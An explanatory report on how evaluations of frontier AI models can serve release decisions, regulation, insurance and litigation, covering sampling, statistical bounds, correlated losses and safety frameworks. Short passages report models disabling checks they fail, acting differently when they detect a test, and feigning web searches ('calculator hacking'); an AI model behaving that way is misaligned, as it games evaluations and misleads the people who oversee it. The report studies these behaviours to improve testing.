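# One evaluation program for AI developers, regulators, insurers and courts

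## Four decisions that rest on tests of AI models

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, or tends to do, with a stated scoring method. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI evaluate new models before release, and they test frontier models hardest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "frontier" to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers use the results in the release decision, their internal choice of whether to deploy a model and with which safeguards.

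Regulators, insurers and courts now want to rely on the same tests as developers. A regulator may need them to check that a developer has met its legal duties, and an insurer to decide whether to cover a company that uses AI. A court may need them to decide who pays when an AI system has hurt someone. Testing is slow and few people do it well, so one program for all four would save a good deal of effort. But a test that suits one purpose may be poor evidence for another.

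### What an evaluation consists of

Before testing whether a model can help a criminal break into computer networks, an evaluator has to settle several things, including which model to test. A product name usually covers several versions, and the same version can perform differently on different providers' servers, because a provider may compress the model or limit how much text it can take in at once. Evaluators should therefore record the version, provider and settings, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

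Multiple-choice questions are cheap and a computer can mark them, but a model that can answer questions about hacking may not be able to hack. The UK government's testers make heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the institute took that name in February 2025. The model works as an agent, acting over many steps with tools such as a command line. The software around it (the scaffolding) supplies the tools and handles errors. Some evaluations also need people. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model's abilities and try to get past its safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

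Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse. Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on to learn about the product the public will use, and with them off to learn what the underlying model could do for someone who got past them. The AI Security Institute wanted access to both versions.

A bad prompt may also make a model fail a task that it could do. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They reword instructions, allow more reasoning, add tools, and sometimes train the model further. If they tune these methods on the questions used for the final score, they inflate that score. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score,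 with no overlap.

A model's score depends on how evaluators count attempts. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has an average score of 10%. If it gets ten independent attempts and any success counts, a measure researchers call pass@10, its score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 65% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can make ten attempts and keep the one that works, while a company that acts on the model's first answer should look at the 10%. When answers are open-ended, a second AI model often marks them against a written rubric, and evaluators need to compare a sample of its marks with human ones.

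The report should give enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the test. An average score is not enough for that, so the evaluator should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, prompts and scoring rules. The logs can also reveal faults that an average hides. Models sometimes take shortcuts, such as looking up the answers online or disabling a check they are failing. They may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Evaluators read transcripts to catch such behavior, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

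### The four decisions

| Decision | Question asked | Thing tested | Deadline | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release (developer) | Is this model safe enough to deploy, and with which safeguards? | The candidate model | The planned launch, often days or weeks away | Delay, lost sales, a useful model held back | Harm to the public, perhaps beyond recall |
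| Legal compliance (regulator) | Has the developer done what the law requires? | The model plus its safeguards | Filing or audit dates under the law | Penalties or delay for a lawful developer | The hazard that the law targets reaches the public |
| Insurance (insurer) | How often will this customer's use of AI cause a loss, and how large a one? | The customer's deployment | Start or renewal of the policy | Cover refused or priced too high | Claims exceed premiums, perhaps many at once |
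| Liability (court) | Is the defendant legally responsible for this injury? | The exact version involved in the injury | The court's timetable, often years after the event | A defendant pays for harm it did not cause | An injured person goes without compensation |

Differences in the "thing tested" column cause the most trouble. A developer tests a model, but an insurer covers a business that uses the model for some purpose. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where perhaps only the screening warrants an outside check. The paper also cites a figure of about two months between model releases at the leading laboratories. At that pace, the developer may have replaced the version at issue several times by the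 time a lawsuit reaches trial.

According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), regulators specify why developers must evaluate their models but leave the method largely to industry. A developer can therefore often offer its release tests as proof of compliance, and the regulator must judge whether tests it did not design answer the legal question.

Underwriting is an insurer's decision about whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price, which is called the premium. Insurers can pay for house fires because the houses they cover don't usually all burn on the same night. But a thousand businesses that run the same AI model may well suffer the same fault in the same week, which insurers call a correlated loss.

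Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents. Legal privilege keeps certain communications, and work done for lawyers, out of discovery. Expert testimony is evidence, often an opinion, from a witness qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. A developer's release tests can therefore end up before a jury that nobody considered when the testing began, with an expert on each side explaining what the scores mean.

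### How much proof is enough

No outside rule fixes how sure a developer must be before it releases a model. Managers must decide under uncertainty, usually with little time. Several companies limit their own discretion by setting capability thresholds in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum on behalf of the industry, describes these as levels of capability that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. Test results inform the judgment about whether a model has reached a threshold, but do not settle it. In its early account, the AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for an outside evaluator to certify that a system is "safe".

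A regulator checks whether a developer has met a legal duty. If the duty is to carry out and publish an assessment, a developer can comply and still release a dangerous model, or breach the duty by filing late even though its model is harmless. If the duty is to keep a risk below some level, the regulator has to judge how large the risk is, so its decision depends much more on the quality of the test.

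An insurer needs a credible estimate of loss and some idea of how far off it might be. If one policyholder in a hundred will suffer a $1 million AI loss in a given year, the expected cost is $10,000 per policy, and the premium starts from there. If the evidence allows any rate between one in a thousand and one in twenty, the expected cost lies anywhere from $1,000 to $50,000, and a prudent insurer will charge towards the top of that range or decline to offer cover. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), said in remarks published by Global Reinsurance, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced."

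In most civil trials in the United States, the injured party has to show that the defendant is "more likely than not" liable, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence, as Nolo's *Preponderance of the Evidence Definition* explains. The same standard applies earlier in the case, when the judge decides whether to admit expert evidence. Under the federal rule, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, the side that offers an expert must persuade the judge that the testimony, more likely than not, rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. A judge can therefore exclude an evaluation before the jury hears about it.

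Much of the difference between a developer's standard and a court's comes from the last two columns of the table. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger. Raising the alarm costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and staying silent costs *pM*. Raising it is the cheaper course when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

In a suit for damages, either mistake leaves the same sum of money with the wrong party, so it is natural to set *F* equal to *M*. The bar is then one half, the civil standard. A developer that thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless delay should hold a model back whenever *p* exceeds 1%. A 5% probability of danger would therefore be enough to stop the release but too low for a plaintiff to win the lawsuit, and the two decisions would be consistent.

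That result would favor applying several thresholds to one set of facts only if *p* meant the same thing in each decision, and it does not. For the developer, *p* is the probability that a model will do serious harm when millions of people use it, while for the court it is the probability that one defendant is responsible for one injury that has already happened.

### One program or several

People who favor a single program point first to duplicated effort. Running nine AI systems through the 222 tasks of *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build interactive simulations from video, took 1,044 hours of agent time and cost about $9,700 in model fees, or roughly $1,100 a system. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over an agent benchmark can cost a few hundred dollars, which adds up over the dozens of runs in a development cycle. These sums matter to a small evaluator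 but hardly to a frontier developer or a large insurer. Skilled people cost more than machine time, and their work takes longer. The AI Security Institute expected automated tests to take a few days and its most thorough tier, with full red teaming and possibly an uplift study, to take several weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts combine elicitation skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Kalkar and colleagues add that many of them work for the developers as staff or contractors. Four separate programs would compete for the same small group.

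Separate evaluation programs would also compete for access to models. Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). A company might give one team that has passed a security check access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off. It would probably be less willing to do this for four teams, since each additional team increases the risk of a leak.

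The remaining argument for a single program is consistency. If the regulator's tester finds that a safeguard stops 99% of attacks and the insurer's tester finds 90%, a plaintiff's lawyer will want to know which figure the developer believed. One well-kept record would at least give everyone the same facts to argue over. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes this case for insurance. It calls on governments to license independent verification organizations (private bodies that check AI systems against set standards) so that underwriters no longer have to guess. Kalkar and colleagues describe what such bodies produce as "evidence, not verdicts". Each user decides what follows from the findings.

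The case for separate programs comes from the older field of educational and psychological testing. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, so each use needs its own support. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that it should be used to decide who moves up a grade, still less to judge teachers.

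The same principle applies to AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that the purpose of an evaluation shapes every later choice, from the benchmarks to the scoring. A common pass mark would not make one test suitable for every decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold because the evidence needed depends on the claim, how severe the errors are, who bears them, and whether anyone can reverse them.

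The broker Gallagher Re says that current evaluations were not designed for underwriting and that they emphasize measured performance over behavior in real operation (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). It wants figures on how often a system makes things up, how consistent its decisions are, and how likely many deployments are to fail together. Even a well-run test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon provides none of these figures.

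Developers would probably set the agenda of a single program, because they hold the models. Kalkar and colleagues fear that investment in independent evaluation could produce a field "highly capable of answering developers' questions" and of little help to the organizations that use AI. A single program would also have a single set of blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum itself observes that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods, and a merged program would lose that source of confidence.

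Neither camp has simply misunderstood the other. Kalkar and colleagues want regulators, courts and insurers all to draw on the same findings, but they also insist that a finding holds only for the version and use that the evaluator examined. Those positions are compatible if most of the expensive work (gaining access, eliciting the model's abilities, keeping the logs) can be done once and the results interpreted in several ways. This is sometimes possible. In the scoring example, the 10% and the 65% come from the same ten attempts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews recommendations for evaluation practice, found much more concern with what evaluators report than with how they run their tests, which gives some support to the view that poor disclosure is a large part of the problem. But rescoring cannot answer questions that the tests did not cover, and the general argument cannot establish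 how many such questions the insurer and the court would have.

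## The sample each decision needs

An evaluator draws test cases from a larger set, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Strictly speaking, the results apply only to that set.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a frontier model in its website's chat window. The model's developer and its regulator worry that someone will ask for help making a poison. Such requests may be so rare that a random sample of the chain's chats would contain none, so they draw their sample from a set of threat scenarios. The chain's insurer expects claims over wrong doses and mistaken refunds, so it samples the chain's ordinary traffic. If a customer takes a wrong dose and sues, the court needs the version of the model that answered that customer, with the instructions, tools and settings the chain was using that day.

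### How far apart the frames are

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts were closer to one another (about 0.18) than to the real queries (0.057). Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, also describes a hypothetical model that fails only on one type of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all real use. The model would pass the test and then fail on nearly all real requests. A clean test therefore puts no upper limit on failures in use unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the test to real use.

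This is a stronger objection to the insurer's use of such tests than to the developer's. As Kaur points out, a collection of attacks could differ greatly from everyday chat and still resemble what real attackers type. That is hard to check because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI started from ordinary traffic instead. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the team compared the predicted rates with the actual ones. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts on which earlier models had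 failed, was correct 54% of the time on the same categories.

This frame is much better for an insurer but still not right, because the team left out ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from companies that build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with file attachments. Much of the insurable business use probably takes place there. A developer that fears a catastrophe learns little from ordinary traffic. The team notes that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

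A court needs the narrowest sampling frame, and it can be the hardest to reconstruct. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. The model's name alone therefore does not identify the system the injured customer used. Running the right model in roughly the right environment is not enough either. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error appears to have come from differences between the test environment and the live product.

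### What a clean result rules out

The best result a safety test can give is *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The test therefore has not ruled out a rate that would produce about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

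The error bars that evaluators usually report hide the problem. The standard formula for the error of an observed failure rate *r* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which is zero when *r* is zero and so wrongly implies that a model with no observed failures will never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula does badly on small tests in general. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which stay sensibly wide when every answer is right.

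A bound also gives only the highest plausible failure rate, not an estimate of the actual rate. If the pharmacy chain handles 50,000 chats a year, 300 clean runs are compatible with anywhere from zero to 500 bad answers, which at $2,000 a claim would cost the insurer between nothing and $1 million a year. The same 300 runs are too few for a developer that cannot tolerate a safeguard that fails one time in 10,000. It needs about 30,000 clean runs, all on threat scenarios.

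Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast rare failures. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave, which can be tiny but above zero even when every recorded answer is harmless. They then extrapolate from the worst queries in the test to the worst that a large deployment is likely to contain. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer can use such a forecast to decide which faults to fix before launch. An insurer would struggle to use it, because an error of a factor of ten could turn an expected profit into a ruinous loss. The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it does not reduce the gap between frames.

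The count of failures also depends on what the evaluator calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure: harmful answers only; harmful answers and any failure to refuse; and harmful answers, any failure to refuse, and gibberish. An insurer would instead want to count answers that lead to claims. It could do this from full logs, provided the test included the kinds of chats that produce claims.

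### One result, opposite decisions

Even users who agree on the frame may disagree on what to do. As before, the threshold for the probability of danger depends on two costs. With *C_w* for withholding a safe model and *C_h* for releasing a dangerous one, it is

*C_w* / (*C_w* + *C_h*).

Under this rule, a test can affect the decision by changing the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model fails in 1% of runs and an acceptable one in 0.5%, and that the two seem equally likely before the test. The dangerous model has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰), and the acceptable model has a 22.2% chance (0.995³⁰⁰). So 300 clean runs lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 4.9/(4.9 + 22.2), or about 18%.

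A developer that considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a needless delay has a threshold of about 1%, so it should hold the model back. Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to cover businesses that use the model. If it would lose three times as much by covering a bad model as by turning away a good one, its threshold is 25%, and it should write the policies.

The two need different amounts of testing. The table gives the number of clean runs each standard requires, still assuming that the acceptable model fails half as often as the dangerous one and that the two are equally likely before testing. The second and last columns come from Kaur, and the same formula gives the third.

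| Failure rate of the dangerous model | Runs for a 95% upper bound at that rate | Runs for the insurer (costs 3 to 1) | Runs for the developer (costs 100 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 219 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,196 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 21,971 | 92,097 |

The starting probability also matters, and no test supplies it. A user who started with a one-in-ten probability that the model was dangerous would reach 2.4% after the same 300 clean runs, not 18%. A regulator and a developer could easily differ by that much.

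A single failure can also matter differently to an insurer and a court. In a test of 520 prompts, the dangerous model should produce about five harmful answers and the acceptable one between two and three. If the test produces exactly one, Kaur's calculation favors the conclusion that the model is the acceptable one, which should reassure an insurer interested in the rate. But a court may be asking whether this model could have produced the answer the plaintiff describes. One failure that an expert can reproduce is strong evidence that it could, and hundreds of clean runs on other prompts do little to rebut it.

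### Losses that arrive together

So far each use of the model has counted separately, but an insurer also has to allow for correlated losses.

An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, can expect total losses of $10 million. The variance of the loss on one policy (in millions of dollars, squared) is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the losses are independent, the variances add up to 9.9, and the standard deviation of the total is √9.9, or about $3 million. With $20 million set aside, the insurer would rarely run short.

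A correlation of *ρ* between every pair of policies multiplies the total variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. With *n* = 1,000 and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 100.9, which raises the standard deviation to about $32 million and leaves the expected loss at $10 million.

Even a correlation of 0.1 can bankrupt an insurer that sets its reserves by the average loss. For example, a shared fault that occurs in about one year out of eleven can produce this correlation. Nobody has a loss in the other ten years, but in the bad year about 109 policyholders do, and the insurer owes $109 million. The average loss is the same as before.

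Selling more policies does not help much when losses are correlated. If the policies were independent, going from 1,000 to 10,000 would reduce the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to about 10%. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays above 300% of the expected loss however many policies the insurer sells.

The assumption of a common cause is plausible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers' models underlie more than 80% of deployments. The report, led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with contributors from insurers and AI developers, favors using test scores as one input to the price. But a score measures how often one system fails, and no number of runs on the pharmacy chain's chatbot can show whether its failures are correlated with those of other customers' systems. To estimate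 that correlation, an insurer would have to sample many customers that use the same model and observe them over the same period, preferably through several model updates. Developers have little reason to collect such a sample for a release decision. Real claims would help, but there are few of them yet.

### Clustered items and repeated runs

The factor that enlarges the insurer's losses also reduces the effective size of a test sample. Evaluators seldom write 300 unrelated prompts. They may write 12 templates and make 25 variants of each, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. If the correlation between variants of the same template is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. When the model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is then roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur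 recommends this calculation only as a first approximation and prefers a statistical model that directly represents how the prompts are grouped.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points if he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points if he allowed for the shared passages. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%, so an evaluator has to calculate it for each test.

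Repeated runs of one prompt are a special case of clustering. They are useful because language models can give different answers to the same question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each combination of model, prompt and settings 100 times, and found safety failures in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. One run per prompt can easily miss such failures, but an evaluator learns almost nothing about other prompts by running the same one a hundred times.

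Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's inconsistency on each question. Repeating each question *K* times divides only the second part by *K*. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the total variance by a third. More repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

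The right sample depends on who will use the result. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, and two models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. An insurer needs the figure for the wider population because next year's customers will ask new questions. A court may need to know only how often the version at issue gives a dangerous answer to the one question the injured customer typed, and for that purpose a hundred runs of that prompt are the right sample.

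Evaluators often fail to report which unit they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's published account of its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval on that rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. An outsider therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate a user would experience.

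### From a failure rate to a cause

Liability usually depends on whether the defendant's product caused the particular injury. A failure rate alone cannot establish that, because some injuries would have happened anyway.

Suppose that 10 in 10,000 customers take a wrong dose after asking one of the chain's pharmacists, and 25 in 10,000 do so after asking the chatbot. The relative risk, *RR*, is the second rate divided by the first, here 2.5. Of the 25 injured chatbot users, 10 would have been injured in any case, which leaves 15 whose injuries the chatbot caused. Pick one of the 25 at random, and the probability that the chatbot caused the harm is 15/25, or 60%. In general it is

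(*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

At a relative risk of 2, the probability of causation is exactly one half. A plaintiff who has only statistics and must show that causation is more likely than not therefore needs a relative risk above 2.

The inference rests on strong assumptions. The people who ask the chatbot must resemble those who ask a pharmacist. If they are sicker, or ask late at night when no pharmacist is there to correct a misunderstanding, part of the excess is not due to the chatbot's answers. The plaintiff must also resemble the average user, because someone with an unusual medical condition may have had a much higher or lower risk than average.

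The formula for the probability of causation assumes that the product only adds harm, which may not be true. Suppose 10 people would have been injured by following a pharmacist's advice, and a chatbot prevents 8 of those injuries but causes 8 new ones. The total is still 10, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the chatbot caused 8 of the 10 injuries that occurred. A similar error arises when a product brings forward an injury that would have happened later. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not show that the product probably didn't cause a given injury, unless there is some reason to think that it prevents no injuries and hastens none.

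If a saved transcript shows that the chatbot wrote the wrong dose and the customer followed it, the court has little need for a ratio. The ratio matters when there is no such direct evidence of what caused the injury, as when a job applicant claims that she was turned down because the screening model was biased.

Release tests rarely supply the data the formula requires, because they measure the model's failures and not what happens without the model. Uplift studies include a comparison group, but its participants usually have a search engine, which may not be the alternative at issue. In some cases, the right comparison is the same product with the safeguard that the plaintiff says it should have had. Evaluators can hardly choose the control group in advance if they do not know which alternative the court will consider.

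### Searching and confirming

A large relative risk from a small test can be weak evidence. *PresenceBench* (2026) examined how language models adapt to the user's state. The models fell below a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases with an added orchestration layer and in 1 of 72 without it. The relative risk is 6, and the formula would put the probability of causation at 83%. But the difference in failure rates was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7, so the true difference could be zero. The *p*-value was 0.116. If the models were equally safe with and without the layer, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. After correction for the study's other safety comparisons, the *p*-value was 0.58. *PresenceBench* calls the result "hypothesis-generating".

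In an exploratory test, the evaluator looks for problems and follows up whatever seems promising. In a confirmatory test, the evaluator fixes the cases and the analysis before seeing any results. Confirmatory tests are needed because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally safe systems and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The software library *evalci* (2026) guards against this by correcting for every pair of models in the data, regardless of which pairs the user would have chosen to report.

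Searching can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer stops a test at the first failure, makes a change that doesn't help, and starts again until it gets 300 clean runs in a row. If the true failure rate is 1%, each attempt has a 4.9% chance of success. After 20 attempts the developer has a 63% chance of a clean record to show the regulator, and if it keeps going it will eventually get one. The final 300 runs look the same as an honest test, so the regulator can't rely on the 1% upper bound without also seeing the failed attempts.

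A developer can keep testing until the results are good enough and still have a valid bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. A classic estimate, due to Good and Turing, is the share of sessions whose type of failure has appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is about 1.2%. Ordinary upper bounds on that chance hold for a single look at a time chosen in advance. A developer that checks after every session and stops at the first good result tends to stop when luck has pushed the bound too low. Li and colleagues construct a bound that holds at all times at once, so the developer may check as often as it likes.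 In their trial on real coding sessions, it was also tighter than the Good–Turing bounds they compared it with.

This bound gives developers a defensible rule for when to stop exploring. It is less useful to an insurer because it doesn't account for whether a new kind of failure would cost $10 or $10 million.

The OpenAI study shows what a developer gains and risks by committing to hypotheses and forecasts in advance. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses and froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. The simulation narrowly beat OpenAI's usual difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but it did not beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Someone who had seen only the 92% and 54% figures would have overrated the method.

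An expert witness who relies on a search that happened to find a failure should therefore expect questions about how many searches came before it, apart from Rule 702's reliability tests. The finding can still show that the failure is possible, but to say how common it is, the expert needs new cases and an analysis fixed beforehand.

### Reusing a sample for another purpose

An evaluator that knows how its sample differs from real use can often correct for the difference, so not every user has to start from scratch.

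Suppose the developer finds that a model fails on 10% of hostile prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If one in 10,000 of the pharmacy chain's chats is hostile, its overall failure rate should be

0.0001 × 10% + 0.9999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.1%.

A public chat service where 5% of prompts are hostile should expect about 0.6%, six times as much. The same set of tests gives a figure for each customer, and an insurer that knows the mix of traffic can calculate the figure itself. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose tasks come from a different distribution than deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, which might allow a test based on ordinary traffic to cover rarer failures.

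The correction works only for cases that had some chance of entering the test. If the developer never tried questions about children's doses, no weighting will recover the failure rate on them. The evaluator also has to record how it chose each case when it makes the choice. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws on automated driving, warns that some questions cannot be answered after deployment if nobody designed the data collection to answer them.

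*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which gives guidance on validity, asks evaluators to start by stating the conclusion they want to draw. They then list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, and narrow it to what the evidence for those conditions supports. The second step is often missing. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) observes that developers' reports present observed behavior alongside conclusions about safety but rarely state how the first leads to the second.

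Regulation has begun to require some of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. NIST is moving towards assessments built around each user's purpose. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) has each organization assemble a set of tests based on its own objectives.

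*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. For an insurer, an excellent estimate of one customer's failure rate, based on the right traffic and with accurate error bars, would not justify writing a thousand policies if nobody had measured how often the customers fail together.

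## Capability tests in release decisions and safety law

Most frontier developers have safety frameworks, which are company policies on catastrophic risk that set out in advance what should happen when a model does too well on a test of dangerous capabilities. Several legislatures have based laws on these frameworks. Both the frameworks and the laws give developers considerable discretion in interpreting test results.

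### What company policies ask of a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do all the engineering without human help.

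No test measures either ability directly, so the company relies on proxies, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy regulators, says that a low score on a proxy can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities. Testers therefore have to try hard enough to bring out a capability before a low score can rule it out, and a high score demonstrates danger only if the test resembles the real task.

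Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with part of this problem by leaving a margin. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google requires a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before most outside releases. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

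In 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further by not specifying which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. Under the stricter original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. The argument is serious, but the new policy makes it harder for outsiders to predict what will follow a bad test result.

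The other two companies also take rivals into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Google considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. A company could therefore hold back a model one year and release one with the same score the next. This comparison is of little use to an insurer, because a claim costs the same whether or not a competitor's model would have caused the same harm.

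Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The study graded written commitments, some of which have since changed, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires. But a regulator or a court usually has to start with the written policy. A company that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make some of their commitments more specific.

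### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to test its model, to keep the model's risk below some standard, or only to publish and follow a safety policy. Test results serve a different purpose in each case.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them by standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code's safety chapter also requires them to elicit a model's capabilities well enough to avoid underestimating them, and to take precautions against a model that deceives its testers.

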